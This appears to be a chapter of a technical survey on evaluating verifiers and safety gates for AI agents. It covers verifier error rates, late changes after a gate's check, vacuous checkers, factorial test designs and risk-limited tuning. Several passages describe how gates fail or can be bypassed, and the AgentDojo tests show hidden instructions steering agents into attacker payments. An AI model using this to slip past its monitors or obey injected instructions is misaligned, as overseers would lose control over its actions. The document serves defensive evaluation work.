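When the verifiers' errors share a cause, going from three verifiers to five hardly reduces wrong approvals and raises wrong refusals by half. Removing the shared cause would help far more. Each verifier would then wrongly approve about 8% of unsafe actions, and requiring approval from all three would reduce that to about 0.05%.

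A small test can miss errors that the verifiers share. If 2% of unsafe actions get past all three verifiers, a test with 100 unsafe actions has a 13% chance of including none that do. A test that simulates the verifiers' votes, as the wireless benchmark examined in a later section does, includes a shared cause of error only if its designers add one.

### A second model or a second source

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured how much a second verifier helps when it is a different language model, when it reads a different source, or both. They generated 2,880 scenarios from 48 types of task for agents that manage job schedulers, data pipelines, storage and access rights. Some scenarios had no fault. In the others, the agent's first reading was stale, a shared source was stale, an update was incomplete, the outcome of an earlier write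 was unclear, or every source was degraded. Half of the faulty scenarios contained a harmful change and half a harmless one.

Two language models proposed the actions, and two smaller ones, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, verified them. A verifier could read either the data the agent had used, through a second interface (the shared source), or an independent copy, which lagged behind in 10% of cases. Every vote consisted of two calls, and both had to approve. The first call always used Qwen3-4B with the shared source. The table shows the percentage of unsafe proposals approved for each choice of second call.

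| Fault | Same model, shared source | Different model, shared source | Same model, independent source | Different model, independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's first reading is stale | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| The shared source is stale | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Every source is degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All five fault types together | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

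Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11.3. The smaller gain may have little to do with model diversity. On the shared source, Qwen3-4B alone approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals and Phi-4-mini alone approved 63.6%. If their errors were independent, both models would have approved 47.7% of the unsafe proposals. Both actually approved 62.9%, so adding Qwen3-4B's check to Phi-4-mini's stopped almost no additional unsafe proposals.

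The result was similar for the votes with an independent source, where most of the benefit came from reading better data and little from the vote itself. Qwen3-4B approved 37.3% of unsafe proposals when it read only the independent copy, compared with 33.3% when it also had to approve on the shared source.

Executing every proposal led to unsafe actions in 44.2% of cases and safe outcomes in 55.7%. The safest voting rule required approval from both models, each reading a different source. It reduced unsafe actions to 10.1% but also reduced safe outcomes to 27.5%, largely because Phi-4-mini rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when reading the independent copy.

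An independent source helps only if the verifier can interpret it. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, and Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, so the independent source no longer helped. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones would probably read the tables better. But even a larger model could not detect that an approval had been revoked if it saw only a copy that still listed the approval as valid.

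Giving the better evidence to the agent worked poorly compared with giving it to the gate. In a subset of 192 unsafe proposals, the agent received a second reading and one chance to reconsider. The share of new proposals that were still unsafe was 92.2% after a reading from the shared source and 69.8% after an independent reading.

Zheng and colleagues also built a controller that chooses which checks to run from information available during operation, such as the age of a reading and whether a source appears healthy. They tuned it to keep unsafe actions below 5% of proposals. On new tasks with familiar faults, the unsafe action rate was 1.9%, the safe outcome rate was 38.2%, and the controller passed 31.4% of proposals to a person. When they left one fault type out of the tuning and then tested on it, unsafe actions reached 26% for unclear write outcomes and 16% for incomplete updates. A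 controller tuned on injected faults may therefore give little protection against other fault types.

### Changes after the last check

All these votes judged a fixed situation. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues let the gates act on a real database while another program changed it. The tasks were changing a database's structure, promoting a data snapshot and restarting failed jobs. Each of eight gates went through the same 216 episodes, 36 under each of these conditions:

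- Nothing changes.
- A harmless change occurs.
- The shared cache is stale, for example because someone has revoked an approval, but a direct read shows the change.
- Another program changes the database after the gate's last check and before the write.
- The write succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again.
- The shared cache is stale and the direct read times out.

The table leaves out one gate, which combined the vote using a direct read with a partial check.

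| Gate | Unsafe writes | Tasks completed safely | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Vote on the shared cache | 9.3% | 48.6% | 0% |
| Vote with one direct read | 5.6% | 40.7% | 0% |
| Partial check as a separate step before the write | 16.2% | 80.6% | 0% |
| The same partial check as part of the write | 13.0% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Controller that chooses its checks, plus the partial check as part of the write | 4.2% | 68.5% | 16.7% |
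| Check of every condition as part of the write | 0% | 81.0% | 0% |

When another program changed the database after the last check, both votes committed the same twelve unsafe writes. All their evidence predated the change, so reading the database instead of the cache made no difference. The vote with a direct read committed no other unsafe writes in all 216 episodes.

Adding verifiers could not have helped. Suppose ten verifiers check server 12 at noon, a job arrives three seconds later, and the power goes off three seconds after that. Each verifier receives the same data whether or not the job arrives, as a gate reading a frozen status feed would, so no combination of their answers can show that the job arrived.

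More verification can make this problem worse because it takes time. In live runs on one laptop, the median vote took about six seconds, or 2.4 seconds excluding model loading. The database checks took milliseconds. If jobs arrive on server 12 at random, once a minute on average, the chance that one arrives is 9.5% during a six-second vote and under 0.02% during a ten-millisecond check.

The remedy is to run the release check inside the write itself, on the same principle as compare-and-set. The partial check covered the technical state and duplicate writes but not approvals. In the 36 episodes with a late change, it let through 16 unsafe writes when it ran as a separate step and nine when it ran as part of the write. All nine involved conditions it didn't cover, such as a revoked approval. The full check let through no unsafe writes in any episode, partly because the scorer used the same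 conditions to decide which writes were unsafe.

A release check doesn't generally make verifiers redundant. One that only tests whether the state has changed since the approval will also release an action that a verifier wrongly approved. Zheng and colleagues found no advantage in adding model checks where the database could test every condition during the write. But many conditions can't be written as a database query, such as whether a proposed shutdown is what the operator asked for. Those still need a verifier, and the release check ensures that its judgement is not out of date.

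The experiment forced the late changes, so it does not show how common they are. In a smaller test with random timing, a change occurred between the last check and the write in four of the 20 episodes for each tested gate, and three of those four led to an unsafe write. With only twelve different tasks, neither the difference between the two votes nor the difference between the two partial checks was statistically significant.

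The last condition, with a stale cache and no direct read, tests whether a system fails closed. The controller passed all 36 of these episodes to a person, which accounts for its entire 16.7%. The vote with a direct read blocked them. Zheng and colleagues treat a person's decision as always safe and available at a fixed cost, so the experiment does not test what happens when a long outage sends hundreds of cases to the same operator.

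### Measuring a verifier's own errors

The voting arithmetic needs each verifier's error rates, which few developers measure. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measures them with matched pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a record of a personal-assistant agent's work, one with a fault and one without. In one type of pair, a tool reports that it has saved a value, but the value is missing from the final state in the faulty version. The verifier must decide whether a stated criterion is met, such as the saved value being present. The researchers made each edit themselves, so they knew the right answer for both versions.

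The test used 637 pairs of faulty and clean versions, 49 for each of 13 fault types. The detection rate is the share of faulty versions that the verifier judged correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean versions it judged wrongly. The researchers' own verifier, Sauron, searches both the final state and the record of the agent's actions, and a separate step compares each claim with its source. The two strongest alternatives were Gandalf, which inspects the final state, and Autorubric, which reads only the agent's final reply. The researchers also tested both with the complete record added.

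| Verifier | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with the record | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with the record | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

The clean versions are needed to interpret the detection rate. Gandalf's detection rate was 52%, but it also raised an alarm on 43% of the clean records. The difference of 0.09 is barely above the 0.08 that a verifier would get by always answering "met". Always answering "met" scores above zero because that answer is correct for both versions in one of the 13 fault types.

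As in the commit-gate study, access to evidence mattered more than an additional check. Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, across 860 decisions. Of these, 354 came from these pairs and the rest from unedited records that people had graded. The score fell by 0.15 when Sauron had no access to the record of actions, and by 0.03 when its claims were not checked.

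Half of the test records contained a fault, but the share may be far lower in operation, and a larger proportion of a gate's alarms would then be false. If 1% of actions are faulty, 10,000 actions contain 100 faults, of which Sauron would detect 97. It would also raise 198 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only about a third of its alarms would be genuine. Sauron also took 30 seconds per decision on average, which is acceptable for grading finished work but would often be too slow for a gate.

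All the faults came from edits to one agent's records, and some edits left obvious text behind, such as a sentence in which the agent admits cutting corners. On a benchmark of naturally occurring agent errors, Sauron's F1 was 0.53 on one part and 0.68 on the other. That task was harder than detecting injected faults because Sauron had to assign errors to 21 categories without seeing the final state, so the difference in scores between the two tasks does not measure how much easier injected faults are to detect. Sanayei and colleagues also note that their results do not cover agents trained to exploit the verifier.

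Sauron also shows that whether a default fails closed can depend on how the criterion is worded. If its budget runs out before it can decide, it answers "not met". This default fails closed for a criterion like "the agent saved the report". In three of the 13 fault types, however, the criterion describes a violation, such as "the agent sent a message nobody asked for", so "not met" means that no violation occurred and the default fails open.

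### False acceptance that nobody measures

Wrong approvals are hard to notice in operation. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that when a checker wrongly accepts, the system reports success, the log looks correct and nobody complains. Wrong refusals are easier to notice because someone is usually waiting for the blocked work.

Researchers tested the checkers in their own published catalogue of agent loops by deliberately damaging the work that the checkers were supposed to judge. In 57 loops, they found 47 checks that they call vacuous, meaning that the check passes if the thing it is checking is absent. All of this code had passed review. One checker was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of known sources, so it never examined a citation to an invented source. The rule "no job in the queue file is assigned to server 12" would also be vacuous,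 since it passes if the file is empty or deleted.

After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired defects in the checkers, the checkers accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work, which puts the false-acceptance rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find those defects. When they left the checkers unchanged and applied a new kind of damage, the false-acceptance rate was 23.3%. The 1.8% limit was correct for the old kinds of damage but far too low for the new one. When interpreting a published detection rate, it therefore helps to know whether the developers had seen the fault types before they finished the verifier.

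Their method damages the agent's work, so it cannot find a check that takes the correct answer from the party being checked. An audit found three such checks, including a rule that compared the reason for a verdict with the reason given in that same verdict. A checker that compares a shutdown request with the list of running jobs has this defect if the controller of server 12 supplies both.

Bhardwaj and colleagues require that the agent be unable to change the checker's code and that the checker not read the agent's account of its work. They state that these requirements do not make the agent's and checker's errors statistically independent. If both are built on the same language model, they may misread the same instruction, which is another shared cause of error to include in the voting arithmetic.

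A faulty verifier can also spoil a comparison between the systems that depend on it. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) compared an exact and an approximate method for locating faults in a simulated decision system. The two methods gave the same answer in all 12 cases. An audit showed that the verifier's probes had already identified the faulty components, which left nothing for either method to locate. Equal scores for every gate in a test are a reason to check whether the verifier's input contains the tester's labels.

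### Voiding runs in which the verifier breaks

In the physical trials by Gao and colleagues, the verifier ran as separate services across two machines, and the connection could fail. A failed request returned a special marker instead of a verdict. The robot held its place in the task and tried again after a pause, and a timeout ended any genuine deadlock. The researchers voided every episode with such a fault, so none of their reported results depend on a broken verifier.

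They wanted to know whether a working verifier improves the robot's counting, so voiding episodes with a dropped connection is reasonable. It also prevents a network fault from counting as a wrong verdict. But it removes the episodes that would show whether the holding and retrying works. The published success rates of 100% and 82% therefore apply to a robot whose verifier is always available.

Excluding runs in which the checker crashes can hide the main risk of a safety gate. Suppose a tester runs server 12's controller 200 times, and the checker crashes in 20 of those runs, causing the gate to fail open. Ten of those 20 runs end in an unsafe shutdown, and so do six of the other 180. The rate of unsafe shutdowns is 8% (16 in 200) across all runs, but only 3.3% (6 in 180) if the tester excludes the 20 crashes.

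Voiding can also change the mix of tasks. If each request to the verifier has a 1% chance of failing, a task with two requests is void 2% of the time and one with ten requests 9.6% of the time. The remaining runs then include too few long tasks, which are usually harder. Repeating each voided run until the planned number is complete restores the balance between short and long tasks, but periods when the network is overloaded remain underrepresented. Gao and colleagues do not report how many episodes they voided, so readers cannot estimate either effect.

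Zhu and Chang handle missing evidence more openly. Their revised verifier abstains when the system under test has not produced enough data about a component, and they include the abstentions in their results. It accepted 55 of 72 units for testing at the first stage and 54 at the second. It raised no false alarms on the 20 components covered, but they put the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at 13.9% because 20 components are too few to support a tighter limit.

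A gate test can combine both approaches. The tester sets the rule for voiding runs before the test starts, applies it from the log without looking at the outcome, and publishes the number of voided runs next to the main result. The tester then injects late and missing answers in a second set of runs and counts every run in that set, including those in which the gate never recovers.

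## Separating the effect of the safety mechanism from that of the decision policy

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester injects the same faults into two complete systems for switching off idle servers. One combines policy A with a safety gate and has an unsafe-commit rate of 1%. The other runs policy B without a gate and has a rate of 12%. The 11-point difference could come from the gate, from policy A proposing fewer unsafe shutdowns, or from both. To separate these effects, the tester also has to run policy A without the gate and policy B with it.

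| | Without gate | With gate | Reduction due to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Policy B | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| Advantage of A over B | 8 points | 1 point | |

Adding the gate lowers the rate by 3 points with policy A and by 10 with policy B. The gate therefore accounts for 3 of the 11 points and the choice of policy for 8, or the gate for 10 and the choice of policy for 1. Which split applies to a team depends on the policy it already runs.

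The main effect of the gate is its average effect over the policies tested, here (3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5 points. The main effect of the policy is (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 points. The two add up to 11, but adding the gate improves neither policy by 6.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the gate's effects on the two policies, here 10 − 3 = 7 points, though some textbooks define it as half of this difference. With no interaction, the gate would lower both policies' rates by the same number of points.

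The size of an interaction also depends on whether reductions are measured in absolute or relative terms. The gate lowers the unsafe commit rate by 3 percentage points for policy A and 10 for policy B, but the relative reductions are much closer, at 75% and 83%. The absolute reduction is larger for policy B mostly because that policy attempts more unsafe commits. A test report should therefore include all four rates so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

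### Every policy with and without the gate

In a factorial design, testers run every combination of the factors they want to separate. Two policies, with and without the gate, and with and without faults, make eight combinations. The fault-free runs show how many safe actions the gate blocks unnecessarily and which unsafe commits are unrelated to the faults. If policy B's unsafe-commit rate is 9% without faults and 12% with them, the faults add only 3 percentage points.

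*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* shows how a factorial design separates the effects of faults from those of policies, although the study has no gate to switch on or off. It used two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and three agent stacks, the software frameworks that run the loop around the model. Each combination attempted 25 tasks with three random seeds under three conditions: connected directly to its tools, connected through the injector with faults off, and connected through the injector with faults on, for a total of 2 × 3 × 25 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 runs. The condition with faults off checks whether the injector itself has side effects, and the researchers found no significant ones.

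Faults reduced the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but part of this gap was already there without faults, when they finished 96.9% and 99.1%. Faults therefore lowered the share of finished runs by 5.8 points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one, and the difference of 2.2 points could easily be chance.

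The comparison of stacks is harder to interpret. Faults lowered the average score by 4.26 points with LangChain. The drop was 0.93 points larger with the stack from the benchmark MCP-Bench and 0.84 points larger with OpenAI's Agents SDK. The first difference from LangChain is barely significant (p = 0.048) and the second is not significant (p = 0.074), with no correction for testing both. The stacks also made different numbers of tool calls, so LangChain met 2.3 faults per run, MCP-Bench's stack 8.6 and OpenAI's 1.8. The number of faults can't fully explain the differences, because OpenAI's stack met the fewest and still lost more points than LangChain. The study changes a whole stack at a time, so it cannot show which part of the stack matters.

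Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns an organisation's written rules into a gate that checks each tool call without using a language model. They tested two agent models with the gate on and off on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation similar to τ-bench, with 250 runs per combination of model and gate setting. The table shows the share of executed database changes that broke a rule, according to a separate set of 16 rules written by hand.

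| Agent model | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% (359 of 413) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

The gate is clearly effective with both models. The difference between the models is less clear, because the runs with Llama also used Llama instead of Gemma as the simulated customer. The percentages are also shares of the changes that went ahead, and the gate reduces that number. With the gate on, Llama's rate is almost three times Gemma's, although Llama broke a rule twice in 250 runs and Gemma three times.

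The size of the effect also depends on the ground truth. The agent has to get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. If the ground truth allows one "yes" to cover several announced changes, Gemma's rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, while its rate with the gate stays at 2.6%.

### The same scenario for every system

Some test scenarios are harder than others, and one system may get more of the hard ones by chance. Paired runs prevent this by giving every system the same job arrivals and fault schedule. The tester then compares the systems scenario by scenario.

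Suppose two gates are each tested on 1,000 scenarios. Gate 1 lets an unsafe shutdown through in 20 of them and gate 2 in 15, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. If each gate had its own random scenarios, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.6 points, so the difference could well be chance. Now suppose both gates were tested on the same scenarios and both failed in 14 of them. Gate 1 then failed alone in six and gate 2 in one, and the standard error falls below 0.3 points with the same number of runs.

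Two systems run with the same seed can still face different job arrivals and faults. If one random stream produces both, a single extra tool call by one system can shift every later draw. The tester needs separate streams for arrivals, faults and the policy's own randomness. In the 1,350-run study, the injector's choices depend on the seed and on the agent's previous tool calls, so the faults can differ as soon as two systems make different calls.

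Tying each fault to a moment in simulated time solves this problem. For instance, the tester can freeze the feed of server 12 from 12:03 to 12:05. However, one policy may read the feed during those two minutes while another does not. That difference is a legitimate part of the policy's effect in a test of the whole loop, but in a test of the gate it means the fault was active for only one of the two systems, so the tester has to log activation for each.

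### Taking the mechanism apart

A tester who knows that the safety mechanism works as a whole may want to know which components make it effective. The usual method is to remove one component at a time, much as the vLLM experiment described earlier disabled a single guard.

Yu and colleagues did this with the compiler that builds their gate. A language model reads the written rules and drafts candidate rules, and seven automatic checks repair or reject the bad ones. Some drafts could never work, such as one that required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two lookup tools that identify customers. The researchers kept the drafts fixed and reran the checks, leaving out a different one each time, so every difference came from the missing check. The results for the airline were as follows.

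| Checks in use | Rules in the gate | Rules that cannot work |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 8 | 0 |
| Without the check that a tool supplies the data the rule needs | 10 | 3 |
| Without the check that some tool can satisfy the rule | 9 | 1 |
| Without any one of the other five | 8 or 9 | 0 |
| None | 14 | 8 |

Removing the components one at a time produces four unworkable rules in total, but removing them all together produces eight. The checks partly overlap, so a bad draft that gets past one may still fail another. Removing one component at a time can therefore make every component look less important than it is. For example, if the gate for server 12 has an age limit and a release check, and either would stop a certain stale reading, removing just one changes nothing. A tester might conclude that neither is needed, even though removing both would let the shutdown through.

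Adding components in sequence has a similar problem, because the gain attributed to each one depends on the order. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) breaks down the performance of Leni, a commercial agent for business analysis, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. The underlying language model alone solved 80.25%. Better prompts and the surrounding software raised this to 89.75%. A verification loop, which recalculates the spreadsheet and has a small separate model compare the result with the task, raised it to 91.25%, a gain of six tasks.

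The full product scored 11 points higher than the bare model, and the breakdown attributes 1.5 of those points to the verifier. Someone who compared only those two scores might have credited the verifier with the whole gain. The breakdown is the vendor's evaluation of its own system. The bare model's score comes from a public leaderboard and a different prompt, so its comparison with the full product is unpaired. Dastidar also did not test the verification loop on the bare model, where it might have rescued more tasks because there were more mistakes to find.

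A formula in the same paper shows how the value of verification depends on the policy. If a step is correct with probability p before verification, its probability of being correct afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the verifier catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the system repairs. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct steps that the verifier flags, and b is the share of false alarms whose "correction" makes the step wrong. In the spreadsheet test, the verifier caught 8 of 40 errors (c = 20%) and flagged none of the 357 correct results (f = 0). The agent repaired 6 of the 8 caught errors (r = 75%), so the loop repaired 15% of all errors.

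A policy that errs 10% of the time gains 1.5 points from such a loop. One that errs 40% of the time would gain 6 points, and one that errs 1% of the time only 0.15. If the verifier also flagged 1% of that last policy's correct steps and each correction ruined the step, the false alarms would remove 0.99 points, which is more than the 0.15 gained, so the loop would make the system worse. This assumes that c, r, f and b stay the same across policies, which is doubtful, since a good policy's few errors may be harder to catch.

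Dastidar also replaced the small verifier with the model that had produced the spreadsheet, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that an independent observer finds more errors. But the swap removed both the small verifier's independence and its special training, and the result came from a single run. Testing a large model that had neither produced the spreadsheet nor been trained as a verifier would help separate the two explanations.

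### Gates broken on purpose

A perfect score is weak evidence that a gate works if a defective gate would score just as well, so Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, also tested two deliberately damaged gates. The intact gate uses 16 checks to decide whether a proposed change to a synthetic health record may go ahead. One damaged version lacked two of the checks and wrongly admitted a record whose medical terminology had no valid signature. The other lacked the checks for ambiguous and unresolvable patient identities and failed the tests for both. The test can therefore detect when these checks are missing. As a further control, Spivey and Huang confirmed that the intact gate admits a clean record.

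Two further controls are useful for server 12. A gate that takes its usual time and then approves everything shows whether an improvement comes from the gate's decisions or only from the delay, during which a late status message may arrive. A gate that blocks at random shows how much of the improvement comes from carrying out fewer shutdowns. In the example from the first section, the gate blocked 26 of 100 proposals and reduced unsafe shutdowns from 20 to 4. Blocking 26 at random would leave 14.8 on average. Random blocking would therefore account for about 5 of the 16 prevented shutdowns, and the other 11 depend on which proposals the gate blocked. The random gate would also allow only about 59 safe shutdowns, compared with 70 for the real one.

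### Recorded proposals and live loops

Replaying recorded proposals, as in the study of database guards described earlier, isolates the gates' decisions but leaves out the policy's response to a refusal. The policy may request missing information, resubmit the same proposal, propose something else or stop. Measuring this response requires a closed-loop run, in which the gates' decisions affect what happens next.

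Replaying recorded runs and testing live can give opposite results. Yu and colleagues applied their gate to recordings of the unprotected airline agent. In the runs where the agent had completed the task, the gate would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes and 5 of 6 bookings. In live runs, however, the share of completed tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6% with the gate. The gain on single attempts could be chance, but the gain in tasks solved on two, three or four attempts out of five was significant. Most of the refusals were for a missing customer confirmation, which a live agent could go back and request, while the agent in a recording carries on as if nothing had been refused.

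Replay is still an easy way to find bad rules before anyone uses them. During development for a telephone company, one instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The rule passed all the automatic checks, but the researchers could see it was wrong when, in replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

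Closed-loop runs can reveal harm that replay misses. If the gate refuses to shut down server 12, the policy may propose server 13, which is also busy but which the gate's verifier wrongly lists as idle, so the unsafe shutdown happens there instead. Repeated requests can also distort the rates. Suppose the system carries out 4 unsafe proposals out of 100. If refusals lead the policy to make 200 proposals and the system still carries out 4 unsafe ones, the unsafe-commit rate halves although just as many jobs are lost. Closed-loop tests should therefore also report unsafe actions per run or per hour.

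Yu and colleagues also looked separately at tasks on which the live gate refused nothing. They report, without figures, that success did not fall on these tasks, and conclude that the gate's benefit comes from its refusals. The check is reasonable, because a gate that never intervenes should make no difference. But it groups tasks by what happened during the gated runs. If the agent happened to behave well on a task with the gate on, that task goes into the group without refusals, which raises the group's success rate and could hide a small loss. Grouping tasks by something fixed in advance, such as whether the customer asks for a forbidden change, would avoid this bias.

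A third approach combines recording with live runs. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a workbench that runs an agent up to three times on the same task:

1. In the clean run, it records every reply from the tools.
2. In the faulted run, it replays those replies but changes exactly one of them, for instance into a timeout. If the agent then makes a call that it did not make before, the call goes to the real tool.
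3. In the mitigated run, it injects the identical fault again, this time with a countermeasure such as automatic retrying.

The workbench reports a confirmed fix if every check that failed in the faulted run passes in the mitigated run. Mazumder and Lia tried several countermeasures on Llama 3.3 70B, with ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. The table shows how many scenarios passed for three of these types.

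| Fault | No countermeasure | Retry | Filter for hidden instructions | All countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Retrying works perfectly on timeouts partly because the fault affects only one reply. It does nothing for stale data, which is a silent fault.

With the filter, passes on server-error scenarios rose from 5 to 10, although a filter that strips hidden instructions from tool replies has no obvious way to repair a server error. In another part of the evaluation, the same agent passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios without any countermeasure. Mazumder and Lia report identical outcomes when they repeated 36 scenarios, but given these figures, some confirmed fixes seem to be due to chance. Repeating the faulted run several times without the countermeasure would show how often the failure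 goes away by itself.

The procedure also tests only three of the four combinations of fault and countermeasure. It never runs the agent with the countermeasure but without the fault, so it cannot show whether the countermeasure disrupts normal work. Mazumder and Lia caution that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not certify the agent as safe.

### When inaction passes for safety

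A system that does nothing takes no unsafe actions. In an earlier experiment that Spivey and Huang describe, a small language model produced 768 outputs and the gate rejected them all, 369 because it could not parse them and 399 because they had the wrong structure. The gate stopped every bad proposal, but it would also have stopped any good one in the same format. In such cases, the researchers treat the model's task performance as undefined rather than zero, because no output reached the stage where they could measure it. They calculate task performance only if at least 5% of outputs pass the gate.

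Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In the airline results, the gate's effect on changes that broke no rule differed by model. With Gemma, the gate reduced rule-breaking changes from 234 to 3 but legitimate changes only from 119 to 113, so the agent did almost as much legitimate work as before. With Llama, legitimate changes fell from 54 to 26.

Llama nevertheless completed more tasks with the gate, 46.8% compared with 22.8%. It succeeded in 117 of 250 gated runs but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change to the database. Leaving the bookings alone was the right outcome in those tasks, so an agent that never touched the database could have passed them too. Inaction can therefore raise even a task-success score, unless the tester reports separately on the tasks that require a change.

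In the same benchmark's shop tasks, by contrast, Gemma made 611 changes without the gate and 582 with it, while rule-breaking changes fell from 188 to 40, so inaction explains very little of the improvement. Task success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate broke a rule, compared with 11 of the 229 with it. The share of all runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of this gain depends on requiring a separate confirmation for each change. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points.

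A gate can also look effective because the policy doesn't attempt the harmful action. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. In the banking tasks, the attack succeeded in 134 of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. The agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of the gated runs, and the gate refused all 122. Those refusals are good evidence that the gate works, but the other 166 runs provide no evidence about it because the agent never made such a call.

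### A common limit on risk

Most gates have a setting that trades safety against usefulness, so comparing two gates at their default settings mixes up the quality of each gate with the caution of whoever chose its default. In this invented example, two gates judge the same proposals, 80% of which are safe.

| Setting | Gate 1: unsafe commits | Gate 1: safe-commit yield | Gate 2: unsafe commits | Gate 2: safe-commit yield |
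|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4% | 74% | 5% | 78% |
| Default | 2% | 66% | 3% | 75% |
| Strict | 1% | 52% | 2% | 71% |

At the default settings, gate 1 is safer and gate 2 is more useful, so neither is clearly better. If the operator accepts at most 2% unsafe commits, gate 1 can stay at its default, but gate 2 has to be set to strict. Gate 2 is then the better choice because it safely carries out 71% of proposals and wrongly refuses 9%, compared with 66% and 14% for gate 1.

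Each combination of policy and gate needs its own tuning, because a setting that suits policy A may be too lenient for policy B. Policies without a gate also need tuning. If a more cautious rule, such as switching a server off only after an hour without jobs, meets the limit without a gate, the gate has to outperform that rule rather than the original one. The results should mark a system as failing if it cannot meet the limit at any setting. The wireless benchmark in the next section includes reference executors tuned this way.

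The tester should choose the settings on one set of scenarios and measure the results on another. Otherwise, a system with many settings has more chances to look good by luck. The tester should also fix the rule for choosing settings before the test. Spivey and Huang decided in advance to use the highest strictness at which their gate caught every severe contradiction and refused at most 4% of clean records. This gave a strictness of 0.6, since at 0.7 the gate refused 18% of clean records.

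At the chosen setting, the gate caught all 116 contradictions and refused none of 99 clean records. With a broader definition of "clean", it refused 5 of 117, or 4.3%, which is just over the limit. The researchers used the same 99 records to choose the setting and to measure the result, so the true refusal rate may be somewhat higher than zero. All the records were synthetic.

### Resting the safety case on the gate

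Running every policy with every gate takes a lot of work when developers replace the policy every few months. A safety argument that depends only on the gate is therefore appealing. Wan and colleagues prove that such an argument is possible, but it requires more than a gate with a low error rate.

In their scheme, the gate does not start from a proposal. It first determines the complete set of actions that it would permit, using its own information about the state of the world. The policy may then propose anything, but the system carries out only actions in the permitted set and otherwise switches to the fallback. If the set contains no unsafe action, even a policy that is trying to cause harm cannot pick one. If the set contains a single unsafe action, some policy will find it. The worst-case probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal therefore equals the probability that the permitted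 set contains at least one. ("Unsafe" here means an action that lacks a guarantee of keeping the system safe and the fallback usable, so such an action does not always cause harm.)

Over a series of T decisions, the probability of any safety violation is at most

α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>T</sub> + η

where α<sub>t</sub> is the probability of a faulty set at decision t, and η is the risk that the analysis made at design time, including the proof that the fallback works, does not hold. For instance, 1,000 decisions with a risk of 0.001% each contribute at most 1%. No property of the policy appears in the bound, so developers can replace the policy even in the middle of a run. A worse policy only leads to more refusals and more use of the fallback.

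The guarantee can fail in several ways:

- **The gate tests one proposal at a time.** As the retry example in the first section showed, a low error rate per proposal does not ensure that the whole set is free of unsafe actions.
- **The policy influences the gate's judgement.** It is harmless if the gate uses the policy's suggestions only to narrow the permitted set. It is not harmless if the gate skips a check whenever the policy reports high confidence, because a policy can always report high confidence.
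- **The policy can bypass the gate.** If it can send commands directly to the power switch some of the time, the gate has no control over those commands.
- **The gate cannot distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one.** As with the frozen status feed, it must then either accept the risk or give up useful actions. It can still permit actions that are safe in both situations.

Wan and colleagues consider only systems with a single gate. If one gate controls the power switches and another the job scheduler, each may permit an action that is safe only if the other does not act. The proof does not cover this case.

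The banking tests by Yu and colleagues show how safety can depend on the policy again when the permitted set includes harmful actions. Their gate ignores the agent's claims about the situation and uses only tool results and the user's own messages, which guards against a persuasive policy. But it permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. When hidden instructions demanded a payment, Gemma sent money to one of these recipients in 8 of 288 runs (2.8%), and Llama did so in 11 of 140 (7.9%) with the same gate.

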